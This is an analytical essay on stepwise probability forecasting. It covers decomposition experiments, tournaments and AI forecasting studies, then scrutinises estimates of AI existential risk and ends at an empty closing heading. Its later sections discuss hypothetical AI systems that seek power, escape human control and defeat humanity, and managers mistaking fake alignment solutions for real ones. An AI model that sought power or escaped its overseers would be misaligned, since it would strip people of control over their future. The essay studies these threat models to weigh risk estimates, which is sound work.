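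## What do experiments and larger records of forecasts add to the famous cases?

Most of the forecasts examined so far are famous because they turned out wrong. People still cite Silver's six stages because Trump won. Mueller's list of failed predictions of nuclear war leaves out the RAND panel, which thought peace more likely. Cases selected this way can show how a method fails, but not how often it fails.

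Suppose forecasters multiply the probabilities of successive steps to reach low probabilities for 1,000 events, and 20 of the events happen. If people later write about 10 of those 20 but only 5 of the 980 that didn't happen, two-thirds of the remembered forecasts will be failures. If the method were twice as bad, so that 40 events happened, the same pattern of coverage would raise that share only to 80%, and the remembered cases would look much the same.

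Kaufman had this problem in mind when he asked Yudkowsky for successes as well as failures. Some researchers have used better methods than collecting examples. They have asked people the same question both as a whole and broken into parts, or scored every forecast in a large set.

### Unpacking the Cuban missile crisis

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has scored experts' political forecasts since the 1980s, ran one such experiment with the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), they asked specialists in world politics to go back through the crisis and estimate, for each day, the chance that it would end peacefully and the chance that it would end more violently than it did. The specialists judged the violent endings either as one category or as six. The six categories separated fighting that stayed in the Caribbean from fighting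 that spread, and divided each into three outcomes: 100 casualties or fewer, more than 100 without the use of nuclear weapons, and more than 100 with it.

Peace and violence together cover every possibility, so their chances should add up to 100%. The total was only slightly above 100% when the experts judged violence as one category, but well above it when they judged the six parts of that category separately. The violent endings seemed more likely once the experts had to consider them in detail.

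Unpacking had the most effect on experts who were open to the idea that history could have gone differently. Those who were strongly committed to a general theory and liked settled answers tended to reject close calls and were less affected. Yet in Tetlock's larger study of political forecasts, the open-minded experts were more accurate. His 2005 book on that study, *Expert Political Judgment*, describes the same problem with forecasts of the future. After experts worked through detailed scenarios for Canada and Japan, their probabilities for the possible futures added up to well over 100%, and the open-minded experts again overshot the most.

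A total above 100% proves that at least one number is too high, but not which one. Lebow et al. (2023) argue in *Facing Nuclear War* that thinking through alternative endings shows that the risk of runaway escalation was higher than people generally assume. On this view, unpacking corrects an underestimate. That is worth taking seriously, because experts who know that the crisis ended peacefully may have stopped considering the other ways it could have gone.

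Suppose an expert puts peace at 70% and each of the six violent endings at 12%, which makes 72% for violence and 142% in total. Dividing everything by 1.42 gives 49% for peace and 51% for violence. The numbers now add up to 100%, but they are right only if the expert had overrated every ending in the same proportion. If the original 70% was right, the chance of violence was 30%, and the estimates for the six violent endings were on average more than twice as high as they should have been. The crisis happened only once, so its outcome can't show which figures were right. Lundgren's 61% for a nuclear war during the Cold War is open to the same doubt, because he also judged his routes one at a time.

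### When it helps to build an answer from parts

Experiments on quantities that anyone can look up avoid this difficulty. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, asked 280 people questions such as how many car accidents happen in the United States each year. Some guessed the answer directly, while others estimated several parts and multiplied them. The table shows how far off a typical answer was for seven of the ten questions. A figure of 2 means the answer was double or half the true value.

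| Quantity | Direct guess | Built from parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents a year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the United States, in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in one year | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants a year | 4.9 | 47 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting the question helped with five of the six very large numbers but hurt with three of the four small ones. An earlier study had similar results. On its six questions about very large and uncertain numbers, direct guesses were typically wrong by a factor of 99, and guesses built up from parts by a factor of 3. On five questions about smaller, more familiar numbers, direct guesses were slightly better.

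Splitting an estimate into parts helps with very large numbers, probably because people have little feeling for them. MacGregor and Armstrong admit that a misprint in one of Armstrong's earlier papers turned 66.5 million cards sent to a radio station into 66.5 billion, or about 300 for every American. Other researchers cited the larger number without questioning it.

Splitting a question works best when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. In the question about Argentine immigrants they were not, since people disagreed about the parts as much as about the answer. One part was the population of the United States, and a typical guess was wrong by a factor of two.

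The errors in the parts should also not all run in the same direction. A forecaster who estimates the probability of each of six steps 20% too low will get a product almost four times too low, and with twenty steps, nearly ninety times too low. If the six errors were independent and equally likely to be upward or downward, they would partly cancel, and the product would typically be off by less than a factor of two.

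The pessimistic figures for Apollo's parts all erred in the same direction. Silver's figures for his stages did too, and he had no better evidence about the endgame than about the nomination as a whole, so his stages failed both tests.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about catastrophes, because participants estimated quantities, not the chances of events. MacGregor and Armstrong note that a tiny probability, such as the 1 in 100 million chance of an American dying of botulism next year, could also count as an extreme value. That suggests splitting might help with very unlikely events, but they didn't test it on any.

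### Sales funnels and forecasting tournaments

Kaufman's own example of a success was the conversion funnel. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* gives no figures on how accurate funnel estimates are, but an online shop can measure each step on thousands of customers and find out within days if its estimate is wrong.

If nothing changes, though, multiplying the measured steps only gives the overall rate that the shop already knows. Splitting the rate into steps becomes useful when one step changes. The shop makes five sales for every 1,000 people who see its advertisement. If a new advertisement doubles the number who click, the shop can keep its other figures and predict ten sales. This prediction may be too high, because a more enticing advertisement may attract people who are only curious. If the extra visitors buy half as often as the old ones, the shop will average 7.5 sales.

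Forecasting tournaments are closer to the famous cases, since most of their questions are about one-time political events. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe the Good Judgment Project, which took part in tournaments from 2011 to 2015 and collected more than a million forecasts on over 500 events. One participant recalled that the best forecasters split questions into steps all the time. This is encouraging, but good forecasters have many habits, and this one may not be why they forecast well.

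The project also trained its forecasters. According to Collins, in *Better forecasting*, the training took less than an hour a year and improved their forecasts, which training against bias seldom does. Some forecasters learned probabilistic reasoning, and others learned to build scenarios by asking what was driving events and what the best and worst cases would be. The scenario lessons included a rule that the chances of all possible outcomes must add up to 100%. Tetlock and Lebow's experts needed such a rule, because it stops a forecaster from raising the probability of one outcome without lowering that of another. A forecaster who follows it can still give too much probability to the outcomes described in the most detail.

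### Do AI systems forecast better with sub-questions?

AI systems allow a cleaner comparison than people do between asking a question whole and asking it in parts. A person will remember their first answer, but an AI system can start afresh each time.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, using 500 real questions about events in late 2025. The set they drew from included questions about whether American regulators would approve an eye drug and whether Bulgaria would receive eight fighter jets by the end of the year. In one version, the AI model Gemini 3 Pro made a forecast from research that another model, GPT-5, had gathered. In the other, an AI agent first wrote three to five sub-questions, GPT-5 researched and forecast those too, and Gemini 3 Pro was given the results before it made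 its forecast.

Bosse and colleagues measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always gives 50% scores 0.25. Sub-questions improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132, a gain more than half as large as the difference between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on the full set of questions. When they resampled the 500 questions 10,000 times, the version with sub-questions scored better in 94% of the samples, so the improvement is probably real.

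The whole gain came from better calibration. The forecasts with sub-questions were slightly worse at separating the events that happened from those that did not. For all the models that Bosse and colleagues tested on the full set, the average forecast was too high, at 37% to 42%, when 29% of the events occurred. In particular, large institutions almost never carried out an announced plan within three months. Sub-questions may have helped by drawing attention to the remaining steps, though Bosse and colleagues did not test this explanation.

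Extra research might also explain the gain. The version with sub-questions used more of it, and GPT-5 gathered most of the additional material two days later. A fairer test would give the direct forecaster the same amount of additional research. The final model could also use the sub-forecasts in any way and did not have to multiply them. The result therefore supports thinking about a question in parts, but is little evidence about whether to calculate the answer from them.

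An earlier experiment found no benefit from breaking forecasts into parts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 different instructions on four models from 2024, using 100 questions. Asking the models to break the event into parts worsened the Brier score by 0.007, asking for a rough estimate built from components worsened it by 0.008, and splitting up the time period improved it by 0.008. All three differences could have been due to chance. An instruction to use Bayesian reasoning, which means revising a starting probability as each piece of evidence comes in, clearly worsened the score, by 0.030.

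Breaking the event into parts moved the models' forecasts further from 50%, by an average of 17 percentage points compared with 13 for the plain question, but made them no more accurate. This is a reason not to trust a forecast more just because it comes from a detailed calculation. However, the models could not look anything up, and some of the questions gave them little to analyse, such as whether a French airport would be warmer in a week's time. Current models are also much more capable than the ones tested.

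### Forecasts over 25 years

Most of this evidence comes from questions settled within a few years, while forecasts of catastrophe often cover decades. Leaving aside forecasts of AI progress, there are few long-range records to learn from. Muehlhauser found that many old forecasts were too vague to score. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published his review, commissioned a new study of long-range forecasts, but that study's results were also hard to learn from.

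The best exception is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and other well-informed people how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about border changes. The last of these forecasts had come due by 2022.

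The specialists did well on nuclear weapons. When they gave a country a better than even chance of going nuclear, they were right 77% of the time, compared with 55% for the others. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports another measure, which uses pairs of countries where only one went nuclear. The specialists' 25-year forecasts gave that country the higher chance 97% of the time, compared with 89% for the others' forecasts. On borders, the specialists were no better than anyone else. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, suggests that nuclear proliferation is technical enough for specialists to know things that other well-informed people don't.

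Forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, as Snow, Kahn and Kennedy had done in the 1960s, but underestimated how often borders would change, at least in the first five years. So no single correction, such as halving every alarming forecast, would have improved both sets of forecasts.

The study also shows how people combine risks over time. If a country has a 10% chance of testing a weapon in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 41%. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more gave later figures lower than compounding the risk this way implies. Part of the shortfall may have been reasonable, since a forecaster unsure of the true rate should give a lower total than one who is sure of it. The scale was also crude, because it allowed only multiples of 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero.

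This can be reconciled with the missile-crisis experiment, in which experts made the total too high. The long-range forecasters could start from one figure and adjust it too little, as people did with Tversky and Kahneman's marbles. The missile-crisis experts had to make a new estimate for each of six violent endings, so small overestimates could add up. So the same person could underestimate the risk of nuclear war over a century when asked about it directly, but overestimate it when given a list of ways it could start.

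### The limits for rare catastrophes

Tetlock deliberately chose questions that forecasters had a reasonable chance of getting right. The changes he asked about were uncommon but not extremely rare. Over 25 years, they happened in 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and that the period was placid.

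They also collected forecasts of an actual catastrophe. In 1997 the same 34 people estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| Period | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the 25 years to 2022, so the specialists got the better Brier scores, averaging 0.01 against 0.06 for the others (lower is better). But this outcome is only weak evidence for the specialists' 11% over the others' 18%, with a likelihood ratio of less than 1.1 to 1. If someone had used a weapon in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. When an event is this rare, whoever gives it the lower probability will look like the better forecaster until it happens.

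The forecasts also depended heavily on how forecasters interpreted the Cold War. Those who thought deterrence was fragile, and that the superpowers had often come close to war, gave much higher chances of nuclear use. This was in effect the same disagreement as the one between Mueller and Hellman, and we can't tell from the scores who was right.

The Brier score also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% scores 0.980 and one who gave it 0.1% scores 0.998, although the second thought it ten times less likely. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such events. The first forecaster's penalty is then 4.6 points and the second's is 6.9, and the penalty keeps growing as the probability approaches zero.

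A better scoring rule can't make up for a lack of events. Suppose one method gives each of many independent possible disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. On average, it would take about 210 settled forecasts for the evidence to favour the first method by 20 to 1 if it is right, and about 440 to favour the second by as much if that one is right. Bosse and colleagues could generate hundreds of questions because they asked about regulators, courts and deliveries of fighter jets, and 29% of those events happened within three months.

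## Do failed stepwise estimates count against low estimates of AI risk?

Nobody can yet score the people who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely, because that would take hundreds of settled forecasts. Failed stepwise estimates in other fields still show which mistakes to look for. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, published his reasoning in enough detail for readers to check it for those mistakes. So did Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, who estimated how soon AI could transform the economy.

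### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* asks whether people will permanently lose control of the world by 2070 to AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. The argument has six premises, and the probability given for each is conditional on the earlier ones being true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
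| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth | 95% | 5.1% |

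Carlsmith published his 5% estimate in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. He never claimed much precision. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

Carlsmith found a 5% chance of such a disaster alarming, but Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the estimate was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares applies Yudkowsky's point about middling probabilities to the report. If each step gets about 50%, six steps give a combined probability of 1.6% and three give 12.5%, with Carlsmith's 5% in between.

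Six premises must average about 89% each (as a geometric mean) to give a total of 50%. Few cautious writers would assign probabilities that high to six premises about events decades away. Carlsmith's original figures average 61%, which gives a total of about 5%. An average of 68% would give 10%, so raising each premise by about seven points doubles the estimated risk.

Soares's own quick answers to the six premises were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He had already got 77% from a version with three premises, and he took the difference as a sign that even he had not fully avoided the multiple-stage fallacy.

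Carlsmith's own three-premise version gave 4.6% (65% × 35% × 20%), almost the same as his longer one. If using more steps had lowered his estimate, the shorter version should have given a higher figure. But he deliberately kept the two versions consistent, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the number of steps didn't affect his answer.

### Does it repeat Silver's errors?

Silver gave all six of his stages the same 50%, while Carlsmith's figures range from 40% to 95%, and he gives reasons for each. Carlsmith also made his figures conditional, which affected his answers. He writes that the chance of a trillion-dollar failure "goes up a lot" once the second and third premises are true, because people are then building dangerous systems that are tempting to use.

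He also seems to have left out little. He thought he should add about a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit the premises, such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. He told Soares that he did not expect these cases to make up anywhere near half the risk.

It is harder to know whether Carlsmith imagined the early premises vividly enough. His estimate for the fifth premise is the most doubtful. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts to prevent it, people are probably bad at controlling them. Carlsmith told Soares he had been thinking of revising the estimate for this reason. Raising it from 40% to 80% would by itself bring the total to 10%.

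The two also disagreed about when an argument needs several steps. Carlsmith thinks one does if it predicts that next New Year's Day a shark will eat you while lightning strikes you, shortly after you win the lottery. When several steps share a cause, he thinks the cause should be its own premise. For Silver's forecast, that means first asking how likely it is that Trump is a really effective campaigner, and then allowing for the chance that he wins the nomination even if he isn't.

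Soares replied that anyone who writes out catastrophe as a chain of steps should try doing the same for survival. His example requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity has a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objected that people might survive without all three, just as others object that disaster might not require every step in a long list. Soares's exercise is a good check on bias, but we can't use it to tell which chain has unnecessary steps.

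Another reviewer, Eli Lifland, argues in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the report should ask about reaching a state where a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than about avoiding one. Carlsmith's calculation counts a world that reaches 2070 without a catastrophe as a success, even if dangerous systems are still spreading and the disaster may only have been postponed.

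### What the reviewers' answers show

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report, and Carlsmith set out their probabilities in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The philosopher David Thorstad's answers multiply to 0.00002%, while Soares's estimate is above 77%. The same structure can evidently produce almost any answer, so the number of premises didn't determine Carlsmith's 5%.

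A LessWrong post, *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), compared the reviewers' answers across premises. Most of the correlations were positive, meaning that reviewers who gave a high figure for one premise tended to give high figures for others. The post suggests that broad habits of thought explain this. For instance, someone who expects technology to advance in sudden jumps will think AI both harder to make safe and more able to take over. The post also warns readers to put almost no trust in the statistics, which come from about a dozen people.

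The pattern doesn't show that any reviewer multiplied wrongly, or that the events depend on each other in a way the conditional probabilities missed. Each reviewer could have given six correct conditional probabilities, and two people with different views of the world will naturally differ on several premises at once.

A reader who can't tell which reviewer to believe can get too low an estimate by averaging their answers to each premise and multiplying the averages. Suppose one reviewer gives each of six premises a 90% probability, another gives each 30%, and the reader trusts them equally. The average for each premise is 60%, and multiplying the six averages gives about 5%. But the first reviewer's total is 53% and the second's is nearly zero, so the reader's estimate should be about 27%.

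The reviews show a milder version of this. Ten reviewers gave figures for all six premises, counting Soares's quick ones. Averaging their answers to each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 7.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's answers first and then averaging the ten products gives 17%. Without Soares, the two results are 5.6% and 11%. Three pessimists account for most of the 17%, and Open Philanthropy did not pick its reviewers at random, so neither figure is a good estimate of the risk. The comparison shows only that averaging premise by premise roughly halved the result.

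Carlsmith's 5% could be right if he had separate doubts about timing, technical difficulty and how well people would respond, but he made this mistake and the estimate is too low if he mostly had one doubt, about whether the pessimists understand AI better than he does. He named "Eliezer is right about stuff" as a possible common cause, along with a very fast rise in AI abilities and general incompetence in governments and companies. But he also thought that the difficulty of making AI safe has little to do with when it arrives.

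Multiplying is still valid if each probability assumes that the earlier premises came true, as the chain rule requires. In the example with two experts, the reader's six figures would then be 60%, 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%, which multiply to the correct 27%. The figures rise because each premise that comes true is a reason to trust the first expert more.

### Ten steps to transformative AI

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used ten steps to estimate a 0.4% chance that, by 2043, there would be artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for an essay contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

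| Step | Their probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Much progress, not complete |
| AGI that learns faster than humans | 40% | Partly achieved for computer work |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the work of one human | 16% | Looks much likelier |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | Not achieved |
| Huge growth in production of chips and power | 46% | Under way |
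| No derailment by regulation | 70% | None so far |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | None so far |
| No derailment by war | 70% | None so far |
| No derailment by a pandemic | 90% | None so far |
| No derailment by a depression | 95% | None so far |

The evidence on the early steps has mostly gone against Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. On the second step, they worried that many skills take people years of trial and error, with each attempt building on the last. AI companies have since trained models by trial and error on a large scale. Todd (2026) counts this among four sources of progress that have all kept working, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. This training has helped much more with mathematics and programming than with physical skills.

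Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure for running costs, 16%, was the lowest of their ten and depended on a comparison with the brain. They estimated that a brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 calculations a second, and thought it 80% likely that AGI would need within a factor of 10,000 of that. A language model needs about two calculations per active parameter for each fragment of text it produces. Even with a trillion active parameters and 100 fragments a second, that comes to 2 × 10^14 calculations a second, a fiftieth of the 10^16 at the bottom of their range. Today's models are not AGI, and an AGI might need many copies working together, but 16% looks too low when models can already do hours of skilled work with so little computing.

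Lower computing needs would also make the fifth step easier. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought manufacturing would be easy if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. Companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. But no robot on sale can do most of the physical work that people do, and the definition isn't met without one.

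As for the derailments, no government has halted AI development, and China has not invaded Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced AI chips are made. But the rivalry over chips has sharpened. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Nvidia stopped sending AI chips to four Southeast Asian countries in November 2026 after the United States tightened restrictions, having already stopped selling them to China. If the risk of derailment were spread evenly over the years to 2043, the years since 2023 without one would raise the chance of avoiding all five from 38% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected regulation and war to become more likely as AGI approached, so the increase should be smaller.

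Changing the first three steps to 90%, 80% and 60% today, and keeping the other seven figures, would raise the estimate to 4.5%, eleven times the original. Even if those three steps were certain, the estimate would be only 10%. The low estimate now depends mainly on robots, factories and the risk of derailment.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated criticism of their method. They admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds", but they deny making the two usual mistakes, which are leaving out routes and failing to condition each probability on the earlier steps. Their steps are general enough to cover most routes, and they did adjust for earlier steps, for example by assuming that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than ours does.

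The order of the steps is a problem, though. If the first five steps have all happened by 2043, then cheap AGI, the robots and the factories already exist, and a war can hardly have prevented them. The last five figures make sense only if the first five describe a world without such shocks. According to a footnote, some steps might fit better in another order. Taking the first five figures literally and dropping the rest gives 1.1%, which is nearly three times the original estimate but still low.

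Their estimate is also a forecast of technology, not of catastrophe. They agree that AGI could threaten humanity's existence, but they set aside disasters in which a superintelligent system attacks once, for example with engineered viruses. Such a system would not need to be cheap, versatile or good at running robots. Carlsmith's first premise doesn't require robots or a wage of $25 an hour either, so someone could consistently accept both his 5% and their 0.4%. If 0.4% turns out to be far too low, a stepwise forecast will have failed, but the error will bear on risk only because dangerous systems would then be likely to arrive sooner.

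### The tournament's record on AI

Sanders had reason to trust his own judgement. He had done well in several forecasting competitions, and won about $4,200 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on particular dangers and *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record on shorter-term questions.

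The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on 38 of the 172 questions, the first to be resolved. Four of those concerned AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI can do. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
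| Score reached on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI improved faster than either group expected, and this caused all four outcomes. Treated as a single test, the outcomes favour the experts over the superforecasters by somewhere between 2 and 4 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if they were four separate tests.

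The experts had no such advantage on other topics. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. The experts predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and assuming no change was more accurate than the typical individual. Trusting whichever group expected faster progress would therefore have given the better forecast for AI but the worse one for carbon capture.

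These misses also don't test the method of multiplying the probabilities of steps, because forecasters in the tournament had to give probabilities of outcomes but didn't have to build them from steps.

Forecasters have since raised their expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of a newer panel from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

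Combining these answers gives between 20% and 40% by 2043, compared with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4%. The panel's definition was looser, since it left out physical work and allowed costs up to five times those of a human. But dropping the robot and chip mass-production steps from the ten raises 0.4% only to 1.4%, so the looser definition explains only part of the gap.

The panel may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress. It also forecast the length of the longest software task that an AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. Todd scored many people's forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it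 most, and experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Todd admits that he underestimated it too.

### Should their estimates of risk count for less?

The tournament's two groups also disagreed about the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100. According to Longterm Wiki, the median estimate was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Weighting the two groups equally gives about 1.7%. The four benchmark questions, if they count as one test, support weighting the experts at most 4 to 1, which raises the estimate to 2.5%. Relying on the experts alone gives 3%, which is still below Carlsmith's first estimate.

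The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether participants' accuracy on the settled questions correlated with their views on risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate participants were about as worried as the rest. This evidence is useful but limited. The accuracy scores covered all 38 questions, including those on hydrogen and carbon capture, so a person could have scored well despite being badly wrong about AI.

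A 2023 forecast gives a better idea of how much a mistake about progress matters. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters to estimate the probability of each of Carlsmith's premises. They gave the first three 80%, 90% and 58%, all higher than Carlsmith had, and the last three 25%, 5% and 40%, all much lower. They put the overall risk at 1%. These superforecasters thought powerful AI would probably arrive by 2070, but they doubted that it would do enormous damage, and doubted even more that people would fail to stop it.

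If the forecasters were too cautious about progress and should have treated the first premise as certain, correcting this would raise their estimate by only a quarter. Nearly all of their disagreement with Carlsmith is about what happens after dangerous systems exist, and no benchmark has tested that. Asked separately about a longer period, they gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070.

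Speed could still affect the later premises. Carlsmith expected people to see quite a few smaller failures first and learn from some of them, which takes time. Soares thinks there may be few such warnings, because AI could pass quickly from being too weak to do a trillion dollars of damage to being strong enough to kill everyone. He also expects governments to waste any warnings they get, as he thinks they did after the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith pointed to the strong public reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which did far less harm than the pandemic. Anyone who expected slow progress and counted on having decades to correct mistakes should therefore be less confident that they will be corrected, as well as bring forward their dates. How much less confident depends on whether Soares or Carlsmith is right about warnings, and the tournament's questions don't help with that.

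Faster progress has not persuaded most experts that catastrophe is likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. It also introduces a dashboard on which AI models make such forecasts. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but he lists conditional forecasts, which make up five of Carlsmith's six figures, first among the remaining challenges.

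## Do failed forecasts of nuclear war count against high estimates of AI risk?

C. P. Snow saw so many ways for a nuclear weapon to go off that he called an explosion within ten years a certainty. Some of the highest estimates of AI risk rest on the same kind of reasoning. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) put the chance that AI will ruin humanity's future within our lifetimes at more than 90%. The figure excludes deliberate misuse and covers only *misaligned* AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

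### Sixteen things that have to go right

Soares thinks survival is a narrow target, because many things have to go right and a failure at almost any of them could be enough to cause catastrophe. He wrote the post because people kept misreading him as saying that catastrophe was the narrow target and predicting that humanity would hit it.

His list has about sixteen conditions. Some concern the world at large. There must be a way to use an early AGI to stop anyone else from destroying the world with one, a leading developer must know of it and have time to carry it out, and governments must not interfere. Others are technical. Researchers must see every lethal problem far enough in advance to solve it, and must do much of the work before they have an AGI to study. The rest concern the developer. Its managers must tell a real solution from a fake one under great pressure, and its staff must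 not leak the technology.

Soares gave none of these conditions a probability, so his 90% is a judgement, not a calculated result. If the sixteen conditions are independent and each has an 85% chance of being met, the chance that all of them are met is 0.85^16, or 7%, which makes ruin 93% likely. At 95% each, ruin is 56% likely, and at 99% each it is 15% likely. The answer therefore depends on distinctions that hardly anyone could make, such as whether a company's managers have an 85% or a 95% chance of recognising a fake solution. It also depends on how many conditions the list is divided into. If someone splits every condition in two and gives each half 95%, the 56% becomes 81%.

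People seldom do this calculation. They call the case for ruin "disjunctive" and leave the listener to assume a high probability, which makes the inflation harder to notice.

Soares expected the objection. He agrees that the conditions have a common cause, which he calls humanity's general competence, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of their probabilities. Suppose there is a 30% chance that people will handle AI competently and meet each condition with probability 98%, and a 70% chance that they won't and will meet each with probability 79%. The average for each condition is still about 85%, but the chance of ruin falls from 93% to 77%. If the 98% and 79% stay the same, the chance of ruin is above 90% only if the chance of competence is below about 11%.

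So the sixteen conditions matter less than they seem to. Soares says so too, naming a rapid rise in competence as the one thing that could defeat his whole argument. His main evidence against such a rise is the American government's response to COVID-19. He says officials banned private testing and warned citizens not to use protective equipment. One pandemic is weak evidence for such a confident view. The response to the millennium bug is evidence on the other side, although that problem was much easier to see and to fix.

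A reader of the post noticed that it also assumes that an AI system that escapes control will defeat humanity. If that had only an even chance, the 93% would fall to about 46%. The post's editor replied that human intelligence is not hard to beat. In the board game Go, only about a year passed between the first time a computer beat a professional and the last time a professional beat the best computer. Go has fixed rules, so this is suggestive at most. But if several systems escape over the years, the argument no longer depends on any one of them being sure to win. At least one of four independent attempts with even chances would succeed 94% of the time, unless people learned enough from the early attempts to prevent the later ones.

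### The charge turned round

Soares and Yudkowsky had both warned others about the multiple-stage fallacy, and a satirical dialogue accuses their side of committing it. Doomimir, the dialogue's pessimistic character, says that two dozen things will change as AI goes from being weaker than people, who can still correct it, to being stronger. He adds that developers may foresee most of these changes, but that some of their solutions will fail the first time it matters.

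Simplicia, who doubts him, points out that this is a stepwise estimate of success. If each of 24 things has a 95% chance of going well, and they are independent, the chance that all of them go well is only 29%. Someone who thought the true figure was 90% would have to give each one a 99.6% chance, which sounds absurdly confident. She suspects the mistake is treating the 24 things as independent. Image generators can draw pictures people enjoy, even though this requires getting hands, birds, colour and composition right, because whatever lets a system learn one of these helps it learn the others. A critic could once have argued from the same list of requirements that no computer would ever do it.

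Doomimir calls the question stupid and does not answer it. A reader of the dialogue gave a better reply, writing that the chain rule is true and that what matters is what each success or failure reveals about the next. People should become less confident that a team will prevent the next problem if it has been fixing problems only after noticing them, and more confident if it has prevented every small problem in advance. Simplicia's doubt and Doomimir's fear therefore lead to different predictions about the small failures of present systems, which people can observe.

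### What failed prophecies can show

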